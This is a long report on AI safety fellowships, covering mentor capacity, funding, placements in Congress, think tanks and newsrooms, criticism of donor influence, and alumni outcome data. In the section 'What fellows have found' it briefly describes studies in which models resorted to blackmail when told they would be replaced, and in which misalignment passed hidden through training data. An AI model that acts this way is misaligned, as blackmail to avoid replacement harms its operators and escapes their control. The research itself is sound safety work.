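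The number of fellows per mentor has fallen sharply. At the old ratio, 100 mentors would have had room for about 270 fellows. The ratio may have fallen partly because more mentors now share fellows. In the Anthropic group, for example, each project has a primary mentor and may have several others. Some of the newer mentors may also have time for only one fellow.

Each additional fellow takes up some of a mentor's time. In winter 2023–24, the typical scholar's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with that scholar. At that rate, a mentor with four scholars would spend a full working day each week on communication. Ninety-five per cent of mentors said an additional scholar would take time from their own projects, and 20 per cent said it would take time from their other scholars.

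In autumn 2023 MATS began testing whether research managers could save mentors time, starting with the mentor Ethan Perez. Each of his scholars met a research manager every week to discuss progress and obstacles. The manager then sent Perez a summary, which he said provided almost all the value of his own individual meetings. The benefit was smaller when MATS extended the system to other mentors. The median mentor estimated a saving of four productive hours over ten weeks, compared with a gain of ten hours for the median scholar. The saving makes supervision easier but is hardly enough to let a mentor take on another fellow.

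Funding can also limit how many scholars a fellowship takes. In winter 2023–24, most mentors received fewer scholars than they had asked for because MATS could not afford more. Kidd has since described MATS as "well-funded" by Coefficient Giving, so a shortage of mentors probably matters more now.

More applicants could still improve a fellowship without enlarging it. MATS believes that a small number of exceptional people produce most of its impact, and a larger pool is more likely to contain them. The benefit depends on whether the selection process can recognise them. MATS already considered the applicants it narrowly rejected "generally quite talented", and the choice between two such people may be a matter of luck. Applying also takes up the time of people who are rejected. The summer 2026 form took one to two hours, so 2,200 people spent between 2,200 and 4,400 hours on it, before any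 tests or interviews.

ARENA has teachers instead of individual mentors, but the trend is similar. Applications rose from about 370 for one course to 571 for the next, while the number of participants fell from 29 to 26.

The most lasting way to create places is to train future mentors. Jesse Hoogland, who was mentoring for MATS by winter 2023–24, runs Timaeus, a research organisation that MATS alumni helped to found. Few people are ready to supervise others as soon as they finish a fellowship, and some take jobs that leave no time for it. Kidd also wanted to start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, who might be ready to mentor sooner.

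### What fellows have found

Anthropic's fellows have produced some of the better-known results. In one project, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues discovered what they called "subliminal learning". They used a "teacher" model that preferred owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those sequences. The student came to prefer owls too, even though the sequences didn't mention them.

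The same thing happened with undesirable traits, including misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic reports that the effect persisted after rigorous filtering of the data and occurred only when teacher and student were built from the same underlying model. This suggests that the numbers contain no message a reader could decode and affect only a model with the same starting point. Companies often train new models on the output of older ones, so a developer might check every line of the data, find nothing wrong and still pass on a fault.

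In another project, on "agentic misalignment", fellows gave 16 leading models from several companies free use of a fictional firm's email, which included sensitive information. They then created a conflict, for example by revealing to the model that the firm was going to replace it. Models from different companies, including Anthropic, sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail. The results show that developers had not reliably trained out this behaviour, but not how often it would occur in an ordinary office, because the researchers designed the situations to provoke it.

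Both projects needed ingenuity more than secret information, which helps to explain why newcomers could do them in a few months.

Some fellowship research has been put to direct use. One of Anthropic's fellows developed a method for blocking new "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It uses a handful of examples to block a whole class of attacks, and Anthropic made it an important part of the safeguards on its more capable models. Other work could help attackers as well as defenders. Fellows built agents that found ways to steal $4.6 million from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

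Over 65 per cent of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the programme. According to an earlier advertisement, over 80 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some papers may not have been published and some recent fellows may still be finishing theirs. Quality or supervision may also have suffered as the programme grew from a pilot for 10 to 15 people to more than 200 fellows in all.

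### Company-run and independent fellowships

A company that runs a fellowship pays for it and decides its purpose. Anthropic's stipend and computing budget add up to about $125,000 per fellow over four months. Independent programmes depend on donors, and MATS's main donor is Coefficient Giving. Someone who distrusts AI companies may prefer donor funding, even though the field relies on one funder.

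Independent programmes allow a wider range of topics than company programmes. A MATS fellow can work on AI forecasting, pandemic defences or pure theory, while Anthropic's safety fellows do experimental work that fits the company's research priorities. OpenAI's priorities range from ethics and privacy to oversight of agents, but OpenAI still chooses which proposals to support. The difference is smaller within a given project. Anthropic's mentors pitch their ideas to MATS fellows in much the same way as to its own fellows.

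Anthropic also uses the fellowship to recruit for work other than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for January 2027, including "ML Systems & Performance" and "Reinforcement Learning" alongside safety, security and economic policy. Making AI systems train or run faster is usually capabilities work, so an applicant who wants to reduce risk has reason to check the track as well as the company.

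Company fellows mostly do not get special access to the company's models. Anthropic's fellows primarily use models that anyone can download or pay to use. OpenAI gives its fellows credits for its models but no access to internal systems. Fellows at both companies therefore cannot readily study an unreleased model, such as the one that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they know far less about the company's work than METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic do. However, results from public models are easier for other researchers to check, and the company has fewer secrets to protect when a fellow wants to publish.

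The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* contrasted the new programme with OpenAI's record of closing its own safety teams, most recently its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Outside researchers with credits cannot replace such a team, because it could examine a model during training and argue with the people building it. They can still do useful research, and OpenAI presented the fellowship as support for independent work, not as a substitute for its staff.

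Both companies want fellows to produce something public, such as a paper or a dataset. It is unclear from their announcements whether they can review or delay a paper that embarrasses them. Anthropic published the blackmail study even though its own models behaved badly, which is a good sign. However, Anthropic looks for fellows interested in working there full-time, and over 35 per cent of past fellows have taken a full-time job there. A fellow who hopes to do the same has a reason to choose a research question that is less likely to embarrass the company. Some MATS fellows are in the same position, because their mentors work for the companies they hope to join.

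## How do fellowships place people in government and journalism?

Placement fellowships pay people who understand technology to work in government offices, think tanks and newsrooms, usually for about a year. Horizon and TechCongress do this in Washington, Talos Network in Europe and the Tarbell Center in journalism. Since 2023, critics have argued that donors who fear an AI catastrophe are using such programmes to buy influence over policy.

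### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of a hiring problem. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder, had recruited staff for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. He met people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and hiring them was risky. It was often easier to hire policy specialists and teach them the basics of AI, he said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). A fellowship reduces the employer's risk, because someone else pays for the trial period. It has five steps:

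1. A donor gives money to the programme.
2. The programme selects fellows and trains them. Horizon's course lasts about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online, and covers how policy is made and how to write for policymakers.
3. Fellows and possible hosts interview each other. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers and choose between them, according to Opportunity Desk (2025).
4. The fellow works full-time for the host for one or two years. Horizon pays the salary, and the host assigns and supervises the work.
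5. The host may then hire the fellow at its own expense, or the fellow looks for another job in policy.

Horizon pays its fellows, so a senator who hosts one for a year provides only a desk and some supervision. The standard salary for 2027 is $130,000, and Horizon adds $17,000 for benefits and $3,000 for professional development, for a total of about $150,000. Horizon says that all its fellows have found a placement. This shows that offices want free experts, but it doesn't show how many would pay for one.

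### Why Congress accepts the help

Congress once had its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which was created in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports over 23 years and cost $22 million a year when it closed, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Republicans abolished it in the 1990s as part of a push for smaller government. A newer team at the Government Accountability Office has more than 100 staff, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, considers it only a partial replacement.

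When Travis Moore was legislative director for a Democratic congressman, nobody in Congress could answer his questions about a cybersecurity bill. He asked a big technology company instead, which made him "deeply uncomfortable", according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). He later founded TechCongress, which has placed technologists on Capitol Hill since 2016. His story is the best argument for outside fellowships, since an office without its own expert may turn to a lobbyist. Kosar broadly welcomes the fellowships but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself.

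### The main programmes

The table gives recent terms, drawn from Opportunity Desk (for Horizon), TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, Roush's *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (2026), AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI DC Summer Fellowship 2026* and the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Where fellows work |
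|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, 2027 | 1–2 years | $78,000 a year for juniors, $130,000 standard, $190,000 or more for seniors | Federal agencies, Congress and think tanks |
| TechCongress, 2026 | 10 months, or 12 for seniors | Annual rate of $73,500, or $96,720 for seniors | Congress |
| Tarbell, 2026–27 | 12 months, 9 of them in a newsroom | $60,000–$80,000, or $90,000–$110,000 for seniors | News organisations |
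| GovAI, summer 2026 | 3 months | $21,000 in total | GovAI's Washington office space |
| FAS, 2026–27 | 5 months, part-time | $5,000 in total | No host |

The Horizon Institute for Public Service says in a job advertisement that it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort. If all 35 received that year's standard package of $113,000 plus $15,000 for healthcare, these packages alone would cost nearly $4.5 million a year.

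In 2026 Horizon also began recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people to executive branch offices to work on AI security. According to Opportunity Desk, this fellowship is for people who already have relevant experience and can contribute immediately, whereas Horizon's main fellowship helps people change careers.

Pay has risen too. In 2023 the standard salary was $105,000, and Zwetsloot explained that paying much more would attract people who would not accept a government salary afterwards. Inflation may explain much of the increase since then, but the new senior rate of $190,000 or more seems harder to reconcile with his reasoning, because Congress could struggle to match it when the fellowship ends.

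Most of Horizon's known money comes from a few sources. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage funds for other donors. The donors behind that $14 million are not identified in the totals, so Moskovitz and Tuna may have given more than Good Ventures' share.

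TechCongress is older and covers subjects beyond AI, including privacy, competition and energy. It placed 15 fellows in 2026. One works on export controls for the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another works on data privacy for Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. The programme's first funder was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. By 2023 it refused corporate money and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford.

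### Research fellowships and other variants

Some policy fellowships teach research instead of arranging placements. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine programmes, Christopher Clay classes GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) as mainly research programmes, and Talos and Tarbell as programmes that prioritise placements.

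Fellowships differ in who supervises the fellow. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows conducting research projects under an expert's guidance. A GovAI fellow who knows a lot about computer chips might spend the summer writing a paper on how smugglers evade export controls. A fellow with the same knowledge in a senator's office might have to explain the controls to the senator on Monday, draft questions for a hearing on Tuesday and spend the rest of the week on an unrelated bill. The GovAI fellow has more freedom, while the fellow in the senator's office learns how an office makes decisions and meets the people who make them.

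Many people do more than one fellowship. Clay found seven people who had done both GovAI and Talos, and nine who had done both GovAI and IAPS. Of the 62 Talos alumni in his data, 20 had done another fellowship, the highest share among the larger programmes. His data come from LinkedIn and probably miss many alumni.

Fellows in the FAS programme, which fits neither category, work part-time to turn their own ideas about frontier AI safety into policy by approaching decision-makers and building coalitions. This is open advocacy, which Horizon says it avoids. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, runs the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which trains people who already work in Congress or the administration. Its director of AI policy, Samuel Hammond, told Transformer that technical talent is scarce "especially on the right".

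### What fellows have worked on

Fellows do the ordinary work of the offices that host them. An advertisement for TechCongress published by America's Future (2026) lists duties such as writing legislation, educating members of Congress and preparing hearings. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow placed with the Speaker of the House, had hoped to work on consumer protection. She worked on a bill to expand broadband in 2020 and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), and later shaped AI policy at the Commerce Department. Lars Erik Schonander spent his year with the Senate Small Business Committee and helped draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar programme for commercialising research.

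One early Horizon fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Another worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, and then joined its staff. Two others worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

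Fellows also keep some influence if their hosts hire them. TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the programme's 130 fellows had become congressional staff by December 2025. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress but fewer than a third could, because offices lacked the money. Kosar sees this turnover as a serious weakness because Congress keeps losing people who have just learned how it works.

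It is much harder to show that a fellow changed a law. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Many people in effective altruism support restricting sales of such chips to China, so the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Banks's office did not respond.

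Banks might have introduced the same bill without the fellow. National security hawks also support export controls, for reasons unrelated to an AI catastrophe. The TechCongress fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee also works on export controls, which suggests that congressional offices already wanted help with the subject. A fellow could still have affected details that outsiders rarely notice, such as which chips a bill covers.

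Statements from the people involved are weak evidence of how much influence a fellow has. A senator's office has a reason to play down a fellow's role when a reporter calls, and a programme has a reason to play it up when it wants donations. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, said on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich stressed that the senator decided policy and that his fellow always worked under supervision, which could be true even if the fellow helped draft legislation.

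### The charge that donors are buying influence

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

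Politico's sources made two accusations, one of which was about ideas. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that people preoccupied with extinction would distract Congress from the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI was already causing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write a White House document on AI rights, worried that Congress would pay attention to AI only once and waste the opportunity.

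The other accusation was about money. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Raji argued that licensing might protect both companies from smaller rivals, because few firms could meet the requirements. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that could benefit their backers.

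The accusation about money is the weaker of the two. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI through a grant for safety work, and Moskovitz pledged to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for frontier models would burden the largest companies and spare the small ones, although many experts disagreed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June. Donors who expected AI to cause a catastrophe would have had reason to support strict rules even if they owned no shares.

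The worry about ideas is more serious, because Open Philanthropy openly wanted Washington to take catastrophic risks seriously. But those risks do not seem to have crowded out other issues. In June 2026, according to Transformer, Congress was considering both a framework for frontier models and a bill to make chatbots check users' ages. This does not show what Congress would have done if the fellows had worked on other subjects.

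### How the programmes defend themselves

Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and does not steer fellows towards particular offices. It also refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation.

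In August 2022, an Open Philanthropy page about the Horizon fellowship said that applicants could include people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's own page no longer included this language when Politico checked. The original wording probably encouraged people who shared the funder's concerns to apply, even if nobody tested their beliefs.

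Fellows disagree with one another. Some have published essays criticising predictions of an AI apocalypse, and the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. But a donor can influence policy without controlling anyone's opinions, because paying for experts in AI and biotechnology, and not in housing or tax, makes it easier for Congress to work on the subjects the donor cares about.

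Letting hosts direct fellows' work is strongest as a safeguard in a congressional office, because a senator has voters to satisfy and can ignore a fellow's advice. It is weaker at a think tank that depends on the donor that funds the fellowship. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding, and Horizon also placed fellows there. CSET said its research was completely independent, but at a host like this the donor pays for both the fellow and the supervisor.

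David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune about the Politico report, described the influence as covert. That was too strong, since Horizon's website named fellows and their hosts, and Politico used the site for its report. The link to Open Philanthropy was harder to see, and Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon could answer much of Skaggs's objection by publishing each donor's contribution every year.

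### The comparison with older fellowships

Zwetsloot and Levine also pointed out that outside groups have long paid for experts in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has done so for 50 years, and in 2023 it placed more than 270 scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies. Moore modelled TechCongress on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year.

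The programmes work in much the same way but differ in funding and subject. The main AAAS programme gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and non-profits, and rarely creates fellowships for a single issue. Moore told Bordelon that he considers it a "red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI. Horizon specialises in AI and biotechnology, the two technologies that most worry its original donor. The Robert Wood Johnson programme is a closer precedent for Horizon because a foundation also pays for experts in a single field.

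In autumn 2023 AAAS itself moved closer to the practice that critics disliked when it placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money, and Horizon gave $150,000. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed the group and asked his friends at technology companies to help pay for it. According to AAAS, the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where the fellows worked. Stretton compared the arrangement to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

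That comparison applies more directly to the AAAS group than to Horizon. The five companies were paying for advice to the legislators who might regulate them, whereas Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in a cause. A cause can also distort policy, but its supporters do not necessarily profit from weak rules.

Attacks on effective altruism have since become more common on the right. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's call for 2027 fellows lists the department among its past hosts. Because hosts choose their fellows, a hostile administration can shut the programme out of federal agencies by refusing to take any.

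### Placing reporters in newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism applies the same model to the press. Fellows take a ten-week course on AI and journalism, attend a week-long meeting near San Francisco and spend nine months at a news organisation. Hosts in 2025 included Bloomberg, The Guardian, Time and MIT Technology Review. Few publishers can easily afford another specialist, and Tarbell supports the salary of the reporter each newsroom gains.

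Tarbell also offers grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for AI reporting in established outlets. *DEADLINE*, a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, lists focus areas for the July 2026 round, including accountability reporting on frontier companies and the use of AI by governments and armed forces.

The Tarbell Fellowship is more explicit than Horizon about wanting to affect public debate. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on an online forum for effective altruists, argues for supporting journalism because reporters can lead the debate on AI, hold the major companies to account and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Most editors would welcome holding companies to account. But driving engagement could mean either explaining a bill so that readers can judge it or promoting one that the programme likes, and an editor would want to know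 which. The programme also seeks people who are "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". This probably appeals most to people who expect AI to transform society, though it doesn't exclude sceptics.

A funder could influence coverage through the choice of fellows, the content of the course or the subjects it pays reporters to investigate, without asking to see an article. The newsroom's editors provide a safeguard because they assign, check and can reject stories. Readers can also judge a published article, unlike a private memo to a senator, but they cannot see which stories the newsroom would have covered if it had received a free health reporter instead.

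Conflicts of interest are difficult to avoid in AI safety because a few donors support so many organisations. If one of those donors also paid a reporter's salary, the reporter would often be interviewing people funded by the same donor. A newsroom could keep the reporter off stories about the donor, but extending the ban to everyone the donor funds would rule out much of the field. Naming the reporter's funder beneath each article would be easier, and would let readers take the connection into account.

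## Where do fellows go, and how much is due to the fellowship?

By the usual estimate, about 80 per cent of the former fellows whom researchers have traced still work in AI safety, but these are alumni who answered a survey or described their careers on LinkedIn. None of the main programmes has published a comparison between its fellows and similar people who did not take part, so nobody knows how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

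### The main routes

Some fellows join the safety team of an AI company. Kidd, MATS's chief executive since 2026, says many alumni would not have got their jobs without the programme, and gives Sara Price, who went to Anthropic, as an example. Others do different work at these companies. Christopher Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 alumni (4.5 per cent) in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* worked at frontier companies but not on a safety team.

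Most of the alumni in Clay's data who stayed in the field worked for non-profits. Naci Cankaya, for example, took part in MATS and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

People usually enter government through a placement programme. One early Horizon fellow, for example, joined the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. Some researchers cannot take this route because certain public jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy, as Żurek notes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring.

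ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists academia among its fellows' destinations. A fellow might return to finish a degree or start a doctorate on a question that came up during the programme. Kidd recommends university to many people because fellows who arrive at MATS with research experience do much better on average. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said the median MATS fellow was 27, about 15 per cent had a doctorate and 20 per cent had no bachelor's degree.

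Some fellows start organisations. MATS says 10 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active. One of these start-ups is Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in an advertisement for MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. A few fellows go on to run the programmes. Kidd took part in MATS's pilot during a physics doctorate and then joined its staff.

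Finally, Clay found that 72 of the 647 alumni he studied (11.1 per cent) had done another fellowship. The share was 20.2 per cent at ERA and 6.9 per cent at MATS, which suggests that people use ERA as a step towards other programmes. Thirteen people had moved directly between ERA and GovAI. Clay thought that repeating a fellowship was inefficient, since all nine programmes are meant to lead to a job. One of his readers replied that some people need six months to change career instead of three.

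### What employers ask for

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They most valued having worked with a candidate themselves, followed by a strong reference from a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic references did not help much, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship lets a well-known researcher watch a fellow work for several months, which may help the fellow as much as anything they learn.

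Employers also want people with research taste who can set priorities without constant guidance. For technical jobs, they look for people who can work in a large existing codebase, which a fellow working alone on a small experiment may never have to do. When frontier companies need people to turn safety research into products, they usually choose engineers they already employ. Fellows have a better chance of getting a research job there, especially if they specialise in something like evaluating language models.

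The main gap among governance candidates is government experience. Many technically strong candidates do not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They also need to write clear memos for non-experts and work with people who disagree with them. Teichman did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, and his report gives impressions instead of counts. MATS also has a stake in the finding that fellowships matter to employers.

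MATS divides technical researchers into three types. "Connectors" start new lines of research, "iterators" run the experiments that develop them, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects. Employers mostly want iterators now. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Kidd predicted in his podcast interview that demand for amplifiers would grow most. Both forecasts are a weak basis for choosing a fellowship today. MATS published a similar report in 2024, and when a reader asked how well it had held up, Teichman said he had not formally checked.

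### Where entrants get stuck

Żurek expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. The public count of the whole field in September 2025 was only about 1,100 people. Even if that count is far too low and many people do two fellowships, the programmes are training newcomers much faster than the field has been creating jobs for them.

Organisations often have the money to hire but lack senior people to supervise, so they look for recruits who can already work independently. Newcomers have few places to learn how to do that. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that one of its managers managed 18 people. A manager with that many people has little time to teach. According to Kidd, many people retrain to a moderate level and still cannot get hired, while employers complain that they cannot find anyone good enough.

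AI tools are making this harder for beginners. Employers told Teichman that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, but junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. The employers expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

A three-month fellowship can also be too short to show whether someone does good work independently or only under close supervision. Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer. Others suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

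There are shortages elsewhere in the field. Żurek reports that vacancies for generalists, such as operations staff, can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. These jobs often require a good knowledge of AI safety, which newcomers usually gain through fellowships. Those fellowships select for research skills, so a capable office manager might not get into the programme that would qualify them. Grantmakers are also scarce, with only a few dozen people worldwide deciding which AI safety projects get grants. Another hundred junior researchers would not relieve these shortages and would give grantmakers more applications to read.

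### What the alumni surveys show

MATS says that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Clay also found about 80 per cent across the nine programmes in his data. This agreement gives limited reassurance, because MATS supplied a third of his profiles and he had no formal definition of AI safety work. He used AI tools to extract the information and judged each case himself, "eyeballing it a bit", as he told a reader. People who left the field may also be less likely to list an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn. Żurek doubts that the true figure for all such programmes is much above 80 per cent and sees several reasons why it could be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

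Other programmes publish figures with even less explanation. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety and unconnected with any of the programmes, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* LASR Labs says in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot says that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but does not define an impactful role or state how many graduates it counted. Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for their survey.

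A newer survey of MATS alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, of which *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 106. The analysis is unsigned, but it uses MATS's application data and gives advice for the next cohort, which suggests that it is internal work. It describes its respondents as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

The survey's employment figures are hard to use. When the cohorts are combined, about 95 per cent of respondents were at an AI safety organisation and about 81 per cent were at a frontier company. Most respondents must therefore be in both categories, but the survey doesn't define them. The written summary also gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", but no cohort in the table is below 83 per cent. Until MATS explains these differences, the survey is not enough to confirm the 80 per cent claim.

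About 64 per cent of the respondents had published something since MATS. The share was only 33 to 40 per cent in the two newest cohorts, whose members had little time to finish a paper.

In the same survey, 32 people said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that they had got a reference from their mentor. Better skills make a person more productive in any job. A stronger CV can save an employer time, but it may otherwise only help a fellow get a job ahead of an equally good applicant.

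### What the missing replies could hide

Thomas-Walters found MATS one of the more open programmes, partly because it published the 46 per cent response rate for its 2024 alumni survey. Readers can use a response rate to work out how wrong a survey's main result could be.

Suppose a programme has 157 alumni and 72 of them (46 per cent) reply. If 56 of the 72 work in AI safety, the programme can report 78 per cent. But it does not know what the other 85 are doing, so the true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent (56 of 157), if none of them works in AI safety, to 90 per cent (141 of 157), if they all do.

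If a fraction r of alumni reply and a fraction s of those who reply work in the field, the share of all alumni who work in the field lies between rs and rs + (1 − r). This range is 1 − r wide, so the programme can narrow it only by finding out about more of its alumni.

The programme can do so without more survey replies. Suppose someone looks up the 85 missing alumni online, finds 40 of them, and sees that 20 work in AI safety. The programme then knows of 76 alumni in the field and lacks information on 45. The true share must be between 48 and 77 per cent, so the original 78 per cent was too high.

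The same calculation shows that the 2025 survey can establish little. MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026. About 101 of the respondents in the analysis said they were at an AI safety organisation and 5 did not, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 23 to 99 per cent, though neither extreme is likely. Alumni who have left the field probably have less reason to answer, which would make the true share lower than the survey suggests, but some who stayed will also have been too busy to answer.

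### Counterfactual impact

Even a perfect survey would only show where fellows went. The counterfactual impact of a fellowship is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If a place costs C, a share p of fellows enter the field, and a share q would have entered anyway, then

cost of each additional entrant = C / (p − q)

Suppose that a place costs $50,000, 78 per cent of fellows enter AI safety and 58 per cent would have done so without the fellowship. One hundred places cost $5 million. Seventy-eight fellows enter the field, but only 20 of them because of the programme, so each additional entrant costs $250,000. Only q changes in the table below.

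| Share who would have entered anyway | Additional entrants per 100 fellows | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | $64,000 |
| 30% | 48 | $104,000 |
| 58% | 20 | $250,000 |
| 68% | 10 | $500,000 |
| 73% | 5 | $1,000,000 |
| 78% | 0 | No additional entrants |

The cost rises sharply as q approaches p. If one donor believes that q is 58 per cent and another believes it is 68 per cent, the second should think the programme half as effective, even though both see the same alumni survey. Careful selection can make this problem worse, because a programme that admits only people who are already committed to AI safety and good at research will probably have a high q as well as a high p.

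The formula leaves out whether someone else would have filled the job. As Thomas-Walters points out, a placement adds to the field only if the fellow would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the role. If half of the 20 additional entrants took jobs that would otherwise have gone to equally good people, and those people now do nothing useful for AI safety, the cost per additional worker doubles to $500,000. Żurek's evidence of a surplus of junior researchers makes this a serious possibility for junior jobs. Displacement matters less when a fellow founds an organisation, since that creates jobs.

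The formula also ignores how much MATS speeds up entry into the field, which Kidd considers the programme's main purpose. Suppose the 58 people who would have entered anyway each start six months earlier. Together they contribute 29 additional years of work. If the 20 additional entrants each stay for five years, they contribute 100. Counting only new entrants would then miss more than a fifth of the benefit. Those early months could be especially valuable if the most dangerous AI systems are only a few years away.

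### What fellows and organisers estimate

The easiest way to estimate q is to ask the fellows. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines respondents who thought this probable with those who thought it only possible. Ten per cent said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months.

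Jesse Hoogland thought that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have existed without MATS, but that the programme had brought it forward by more than a year. He can describe his plans at the time, but he cannot know how his career would have gone without the programme. Alumni who are grateful to a programme may also give it too much credit.

Thomas-Walters was struck that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She thinks people this determined are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. But someone willing to work unpaid might still have had no mentor without MATS, so the answer is better evidence of their commitment than of what they would have done otherwise.

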